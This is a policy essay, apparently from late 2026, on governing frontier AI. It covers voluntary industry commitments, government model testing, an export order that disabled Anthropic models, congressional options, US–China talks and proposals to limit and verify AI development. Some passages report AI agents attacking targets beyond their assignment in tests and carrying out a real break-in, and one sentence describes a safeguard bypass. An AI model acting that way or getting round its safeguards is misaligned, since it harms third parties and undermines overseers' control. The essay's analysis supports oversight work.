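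Martin objects most strongly to the Accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded this way. He finds "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. He also considers the Accord less detailed than the commitments that companies made under President Biden. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to having people inside and outside the company try to misuse their models, and named the areas these tests would cover.

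Other critics in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* complain that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" and has no consequences for a breach. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes that it doesn't mention pacing, which several signatories had endorsed two weeks earlier. No clause requires anyone to stop training or delay a release, so a company could follow the Accord and still race its competitors.

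The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", may also have some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains that a company that breaks a public commitment may be acting deceptively. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this as a way to punish broken promises without a new regulator.

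Martin's point about wording limits this route, because a company can't easily break a statement of belief. But the Accord ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a much better basis for a case. Even then, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company first, and can seek fines only if the company violates it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating several AI companies under the same law, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The threat of enforcement is therefore real, but enforcement would be slow and would come only after a company had broken its commitment.

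On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms the internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for implementing its internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum standards for those controls in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

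The Accord's dates make it easier to verify, because anyone can ask a company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But the steps are in an odd order. Companies will hire auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are due, and the board committee may review compliance with standards that are days old. The companies also write these standards themselves. The useful details will be in the auditors' contracts, which should establish whether auditors can see unreleased models, talk to staff freely and publish an unfavourable finding. OpenAI's terms for Apollo cover some of these points, and the other five signatories could adopt at least those terms.

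The administration has also begun to use firmer language. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* notes that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy, said in October that developers must report security incidents. The bills that would make this a legal requirement had not passed. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which is around 1 February, just after the companies' second deadline.

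### Whether governments can test what they regulate

To use any power stronger than requiring disclosure, a government needs people who understand the models. The main American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to submit their models. CAISI did not say which models it had tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluations changed any release.

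OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on biological and nuclear weapons. This is a good reason for government testers to handle the most sensitive questions. A private evaluator may know how to get a dangerous answer out of a model but lack the clearance to judge how much that answer would help a weapons programme.

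But a law that requires tests doesn't ensure that anyone is able to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing duties without saying that they have to be done in order, or what has to be in place first. Reports and audits will be comparable only once somebody has developed common methods for them. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 rules out a new federal agency for AI, so this work will probably fall to CAISI. It will be a lot of work, given that METR's reviewers struggled to get through the records of just one incident, the Hugging Face attack.

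Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its work on OpenAI's Astra shows why a second tester is useful. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The British testers gave both models simulated hacking tasks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The two sets of tests measured different behaviour, so both can be right, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have judged Astra much more favourably.

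The institute depends on goodwill, however. In September it did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had received early access. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

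The US dropped the restriction in October after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he admits that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had no law it could use to demand access. The EU has one, at least for models that companies want to sell there, which makes its testers less vulnerable to intervention by the US government.

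### The order that switched off two models

In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, a more capable model, to a small group of approved users. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It disabled both models for everyone that day, presumably because it could not quickly check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

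Dasgupta (2026) explains in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* that the department acted under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Companies have few ways to fight such an order, because Congress exempted decisions under the export control statute from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court. They can still bring constitutional claims, but these are slow.

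The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's understanding that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had received only verbal details. It replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government before releasing Fable.

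The models were unavailable for 18 days. Zafar (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that the department had lifted the controls but had still not explained them.

Officials may have had a good reason for the June order that they couldn't share, but their earlier dispute with Anthropic is grounds for suspicion. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* recounts. No public evidence connects that dispute to the order. But outsiders could not have told a genuine emergency from a punishment, because the order came without published reasons, an independent assessment or a quick appeal.

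The episode also weakens the common argument that safety regulation would give politicians a dangerous new power over AI companies, because they already have that power. Amodei's proposal would give them one that is stronger in some respects, but the government could use it only after an outside assessment and only for four kinds of risk. Such a law would protect developers only if it also stopped officials from using export rules to get around those limits.

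*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for powers between inaction and a complete shutdown. For example, a regulator could order a developer to disable one function or restrict a model to verified users while the regulator investigates. These smaller steps would be easier to justify on incomplete evidence than a shutdown, and easier to reverse. They would also have suited this case, because the alleged problem concerned one use of one model.

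### When companies shape the rules

The government can also lack independence from the companies. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, warns that AI companies may use safety concerns to obtain regulations that work as a "moat" against competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

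The accusation has some basis. A company with thousands of employees can afford mandatory tests more easily than a start-up can, and it has more experts to offer officials who are drafting the standards. But the compute threshold in Amodei's plan would exempt developers that don't train very large models, and his own company would be among the first to have a release blocked. A better warning sign would be a rule that requires paperwork from every developer without giving anyone the power to block releases by the leading companies.

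The choice of auditor is a less visible way to influence an audit. The Cato Institute likes the Accord because companies can choose auditors who need no government licence, which avoids the usual problems of state licensing. But this also makes auditors dependent on the companies they judge. Paying auditors from a public fund and having a regulator assign them to companies would remove much of this pressure, but a hostile administration could then send a hostile auditor. Rotating assignments among several approved organisations would limit both risks.

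Fist and colleagues would avoid any new apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They also want rules that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. The June order did badly by that standard, because it took away an American company's best models while, by Anthropic's account, its competitors kept offering the same capability.

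### What the new Congress could pass

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. Podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats among the 435 members of the House and 56 among the 100 senators. A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI bill supported by every Democrat would need four Republicans, which seems achievable. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, responding to the June order by saying that it was now Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

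Trump opposes binding safety rules and can veto a bill. If everyone votes, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which means 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks some measures could attract that many:

- a requirement to protect model weights against theft by foreign governments;
- protection for whistleblowers at AI companies;
- compulsory incident reports to Congress;
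- perhaps a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut a system down.

He is more confident about the security requirement than about the others. All of these requirements except the kill switch are near the mild end of the scale. He does not expect a supermajority for rules that would slow development, let alone for licensing.

Congress can also attach AI provisions to bills that a president is reluctant to block, such as the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July that three bills on chip exports were set to be included in the Senate's version of that bill. Wiblin would use this route to fund CAISI properly. A president can still veto the defence bill, as Trump did in December 2020, but both chambers overrode him within ten days. A provision inside that bill may therefore gain a supermajority it could never win alone.

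Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. A committee can call company executives to testify under oath, and Wiblin suggests asking which models they are training, how much compute these use, and whether the companies have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Hearings could give Congress much of the information a disclosure law would require, though only when it asks. If a company refused a subpoena, Congress might have to spend months in court or rely on the Justice Department to prosecute.

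Wiblin expects that anything stronger would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He advises people to draft good legislation now, because he thinks that after such an incident legislators would be angrier and on average less informed, and might come to see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself. He expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence". A president could already use the existing export rules against a company on the evening of the incident.

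## Agreements between states to limit AI development

Congress could forbid American companies to train a dangerous model, but a Chinese company could still train one, which is Treasury Secretary Bessent's reason for not pausing AI development. Several groups have therefore drafted agreements under which rival governments would accept the same limits, but none is close to adoption. So far, the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and have reportedly made an unwritten promise about military AI.

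### Technologies that people held back

In 2022 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected examples of successful containment, whereas Suleyman's history of technology mostly lists failures. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

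States and investors have often held back from technologies for reasons other than safety. Infighting among officials delayed India's nuclear weapons, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. According to Maas, concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure led to restraint in only a few cases. Those cases are the relevant ones for AI, because a weapon that a state dropped for its cost is a poor guide to whether states would limit a technology they badly want.

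Selection effects distort the record of restraint in both directions. People remember the weapons that exist and the arms control that collapsed, while cancelled projects get little attention, if anybody documented them at all. Historians may also assume that a technology could never have worked when in fact a government chose not to build it. Maas concludes that people underestimate how common restraint has been. But anyone who searches for cancelled projects will find plenty, including many that offered little, so his list cannot show how often restraint succeeds when the potential gains are large, and neither can Suleyman's.

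Suleyman and Maas both include Tokugawa Japan among their historical cases. Suleyman treats its resistance to foreign technology as a long-run failure, while Maas counts its 250-year ban on firearms as a remarkable delay. Maas's standard is more useful for AI, since most current proposals are for a delay of years or decades.

Maas also found that restraint was easier when a technology needed a long effort with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI had few of these features when he wrote. Polls on safety rules suggest that it now has one more, public dislike.

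### Asilomar, Montreal and the bomb

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. Scientists worldwide seem to have observed the pause. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required riskier experiments to use stronger laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them later, as the experiments proved less dangerous than Berg's group had feared.

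Like recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, frontier AI has a small community of experts who know each other, and its safety frameworks copy the biologists' idea of matching precautions to danger. But the biologists mostly worked in universities on public money, so their seven-month pause cost them little revenue, and funders could discipline anyone who ignored the rules that followed. Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, opened only in 1976. AI is already a commercial industry, which helps to explain why no developer stopped when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023.

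The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restrained an industry that was already profitable. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Its drafters addressed countries' fear of complying alone. The treaty took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. From 1990 a fund helped poorer members with the cost. Members can also tighten the limits on a gas the treaty already covers without ratifying a new treaty. A similar provision would be very useful in an AI agreement, because any numerical limit set today will soon be out of date.

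Advanced chips offer similar leverage. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and most of the designs come from Nvidia. But AI lacks a substitute. CFC producers could sell replacement gases, whereas companies that want superintelligence don't regard the specialised systems Suleyman favours as equivalent. The evidence about AI is also harder to interpret. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, but they could at least measure ozone.

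Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI in stakes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them, accepted inspections and got access to civil nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

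AI resembles nuclear technology in its military value, in the overlap between civil and dangerous uses, and in its need for scarce materials. But a thief can copy model weights, unlike enriched uranium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the leading powers keep their weapons while requiring other states to forgo them. An agreement on frontier AI would have to require the leaders to stop, which is much harder to negotiate. Aaron Scher works on such an agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be lethal. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he cites nuclear treaties as evidence that states have done similar things before, but warns his audience not to think of his proposal as normal.

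### Six proposals compared

Current proposals range from a ban that might last decades to common standards for keeping models contained.

| Proposal | What it limits | When the limit applies | Who takes part | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At once | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
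| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Once the agreement is in force | A coalition led by the US and China, open to all states | Proof that developers can proceed safely, possibly after decades |
| *AI 2040* | The speed of progress towards superintelligence | Once the US and China have a deal | The major powers, with several companies still developing | A planned arrival in 2040 |
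| Institute for Progress | The riskiest automated AI research | When that research crosses a danger threshold | The US, with preparation for agreements with others | No fixed date |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Dangers that negotiators still have to name | By the end of 2026 | States in general | No fixed date |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | How developers contain their models | Once a body has set standards | States that join an international body | No fixed date |

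The 2025 statement has drawn unusually mixed support. Miotti lists among its backers Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement is short and does not set out how a ban would be implemented. It also requires consensus before the ban is lifted, which would be very hard to reach because some people in the field expect extinction and others, like LeCun, are not worried about it. If consensus means that nearly everyone agrees, a small minority could prolong the ban indefinitely.

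*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times as many operations as it would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

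They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly right for efficient training, together they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. The chip rule therefore makes a serious secret violation slow, but it cannot stop many people from exceeding the lower threshold without permission.

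The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of training. This ban is the most intrusive part of the draft. Ideas about training are harder to police than chips, which take up space and use electricity, because they can spread in a conversation. Governments also have little experience of policing the spread of ideas in a civilian field.

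The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers slowing the development of superintelligence to banning it. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group recommends but does not predict. According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would continue to scale up their models under a "verified slowdown" and would publish everything except the model weights. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the period would not feel slow to most people, since only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario.

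One contributor argues in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that the length of a delay matters less than how much safety work developers do during it and how much speed they can give up for safety. This fits Carlsmith's point that a halt without research gains little. The argument also explains why Plan A lets compute grow, which a ban would not.

MIRI's draft would suppress research that leads towards superintelligence, whereas *AI 2040* would publish it so that outsiders can check it. Publication makes it easier to write sensible rules and harder for one company to gain a secret advantage. But if the deal collapsed, every developer would know its rivals' best methods and could race from nearly the same starting point. The contributor accepts part of this problem and wants measures set up beforehand to make compute easier to control after a collapse.

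Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, want the government to define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once developers crossed that threshold, incentives would push them to move resources from the most dangerous research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing models. Fist and colleagues are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would have few downsides, or clear benefits, if the danger never arrived, such as better technology for verifying agreements. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. China could reasonably see that as a reason to distrust the offer of an agreement.

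Conditional pacing is politically easier than a ban because states don't have to slow development until the threshold is reached. Its weakness is that governments have to recognise when that happens, which is hard because the best evidence is inside the companies and research done by AI systems could speed up within months.

More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international red lines in September 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted these in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not specify what the lines should be. Many of the same people had signed an earlier statement that proposed bans on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities during tests. Senior Chinese scientists signed both. The intrusions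 of 2026 crossed a red line on the earlier list at several companies. Such red lines are easy to endorse because nobody defends the outcomes they describe, but they don't specify which training runs a developer should cancel. Weeks before the deadline, the two leading AI powers had not announced any red lines of this kind.

The open letter that scientists wrote in October 2026, after those intrusions, calls only for an international body to set standards for containment. This is the closest of the six to Asilomar, since it would govern how developers handle dangerous models but still let them build such models. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep their agents from attacking strangers, and no state would have to give up a lead. The standards would do little about a model that is dangerous even when its developer follows them.

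### How an agreement would end

Most of these plans are clearer about starting than about stopping. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the AI Futures plan half a deal. The plan details how governments would see all use of compute but, according to the critique, has no procedures for deciding what to do with that information. If American officials thought a new model was safe and Chinese officials disagreed, someone would need the authority to settle the disagreement.

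*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible exit conditions and recommends a fixed period of restraint. A new organisation, founded when the period begins, would use the time to work out when development can safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

A fixed-term agreement is more realistic than asking negotiators to write the safety test now, when nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because it originally ran for 25 years and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But a known end date gives every party a reason to prepare for the limits to expire. A country could legally stockpile chips and refine its plans, then start racing as soon as they did. Keeping the limits in place until members agree to change them would reduce this temptation, though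 it would also let one member prevent the limits from ending.

Few governments will sign a treaty they can never leave, so an agreement to limit AI would have to allow withdrawal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. AI develops fast enough that a state that spent three months assembling chips could be well ahead when it became free to use them. Withdrawal terms would therefore need to keep inspectors and limits in place until the other states had time to respond.

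### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Official talks on AI between the United States and China go back to a meeting of their presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

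At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry gave a similar account. The clearest difference was that the White House claimed both sides would now use Trump's term "super intelligence", while the ministry kept using "AI". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the countries would jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

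An incident channel could prevent the US or China from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a runaway AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. But the September announcements did not settle how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

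The channel also depends on what governments know. If the Hugging Face attack had hit a Chinese bank instead, American officials could have called their counterparts on the first day but would have had no explanation to give, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents. Fast domestic incident reporting would improve the channel as much as any provision in the diplomatic text.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That would be an advance, because governments that measure danger differently cannot agree on a threshold. On 16 November, however, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in rented data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Trump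 and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

The accounts of that meeting differ in substance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The United States had published no account by the following day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent then told an American television channel that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

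VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the promise to keep humans in control of military AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's summary did not mention limits on military systems either, and raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice. One commander might approve a whole operation and leave each strike to software, while another might confirm every target. Until the governments choose between these readings, both could keep the promise while doing very different things. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found at the end of November that neither government had explained how the promise would work.

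Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a timetable. The announcement was still a change of tone from September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has kept his wider objections, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

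Neither president has publicly accepted a cap on training, a pause, a shared danger threshold or inspections. Neither government has offered a deal in which the US relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint. The Chinese economist Cui Fan suggests in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the US wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems a fair description of American policy, which limits what China can gain from a deal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

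### Whether an agreement would reward cheats

An honest government might stop while a dishonest one continued in secret and won the race. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. The danger seems greater when competitors are close in capability, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts the American lead in frontier models at "mere months".

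A violator gains more from cheating when the legal limit is close to a decisive result, which is an argument for low limits. If states may train models just short of superintelligence, a violator needs only one more step, but with a limit of 10^24 training operations it has much further to go, without buying chips openly or hiring well-known researchers. The distance shrinks as algorithms improve, and Miotti expects that within a few years the necessary hardware might be too small to monitor. An agreement that would work today could therefore fail later, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own.

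The fair comparison for a treaty that some states might break is a world with no agreement, where rivals can develop AI openly. A state that cheats might progress more slowly than an open competitor, even if it is never caught, because it has to hide its work. But this argument persuades only governments that fear the technology itself. A government that fears only losing to China would prefer an open race that it leads to a treaty that gives China time to catch up.

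Countries that never sign could also undermine an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies would catch up in around six months if the US paused alone, and that others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and would offer members access to AI infrastructure and sanction countries that refuse. Like the Montreal trade rules, these measures give countries an economic reason to join, but they work only while the coalition controls the supply of chips.

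### Who would gain power

An agreement run by the two leading AI powers could preserve their advantage over other countries. MIRI's draft starts with an executive council of only the US and China, because fewer members can change the rules faster. The council could admit others later, but those countries would live under limits they had little part in setting. Many are already in a weak position. According to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), states without frontier models can either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners may withhold services or steal data, or use less AI and fall behind.

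In one respect, a halt to frontier AI development would help countries that trail the leaders, because the gap would stop growing. But deciding who may train models, carry out inspections and own chips would be a form of power, and a two-member council could abuse it. Giving other states seats and a guaranteed right to use existing models would reduce that danger, though it would also slow the process. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a worse inequality and has lasted more than half a century, though its members without nuclear weapons still complain about it.

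The other fear is that governments would spy on their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. The machines they want to watch are expensive and sit in data centres, so ordinary people would rarely notice the chip rules. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the AI Futures plan in a similar way, but says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to cap sales or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. Regulation would then affect the hardware people have at home. Enforcing MIRI's research bans would also mean asking what scientists are working on and who they discuss it with.

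### Resilience instead of limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands is the wrong goal. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly even when inventions come fast. In their view, enforcing a limit would become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, and the limit would leave the world dependent on a few developers, so that one flaw or bad decision could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks do damage, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them, and by improving the controls that already make it hard to turn biological knowledge into a weapon.

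Much of this is worth doing whatever one thinks of treaties. A hospital with secure software is safer from criminals, foreign armies and escaped AI agents, and its government can pay for the security fixes without China's consent. Resilience also helps if a treaty fails. A government can pursue both, and Fist and colleagues recommend resilience alongside verification and diplomacy.

Slow adoption, however, protects people only from systems that have to be adopted before they can do harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test, and that capability did not take decades to reach the outside world. Defences also take time to build, and limiting AI development is one way to provide that time.

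The deeper disagreement is about whether AI could cause a disaster from which nobody recovers. Resilience means recovering from harm and learning from it, which is how societies have dealt with fires, crashes and most epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a loss of control over superintelligence as too speculative to justify drastic policies that would certainly do harm. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Their conclusion follows if 10% is anywhere near right, but the figure comes from expert opinion about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A government unsure whom to believe could begin with defences, incident reports and shared tests, which have few drawbacks if the danger is small. It would still have to decide how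 long it can wait before preparing a limit, because enforcing one depends on a concentrated chip supply, which may not last.

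## How compliance could be verified

A government that accepts a limit on AI development will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it, and verification means gathering that evidence. In an assurance game, good evidence may be enough to keep both sides restrained. But the evidence has to arrive early, because a state gains little from learning about a secret project that has already succeeded.

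Most of the evidence would come from chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out three tasks:

- find the compute;
- show that nobody is using the known compute for a large training run;
- show that evaluations are authentic, so that test results describe the model a developer really uses.

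Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They aim to make cheating far harder, for example by making a secret training run take over 100 times as long, but they don't expect to make it impossible.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors could begin with ordinary methods. Each country would declare its data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check that a random sample of the declared chips is there, and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of chips and their owners could be ready in under a year. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

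A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer from the declared location while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state, and expect better ones to take at least two years.

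New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip before it leaves the factory. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips already sold, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

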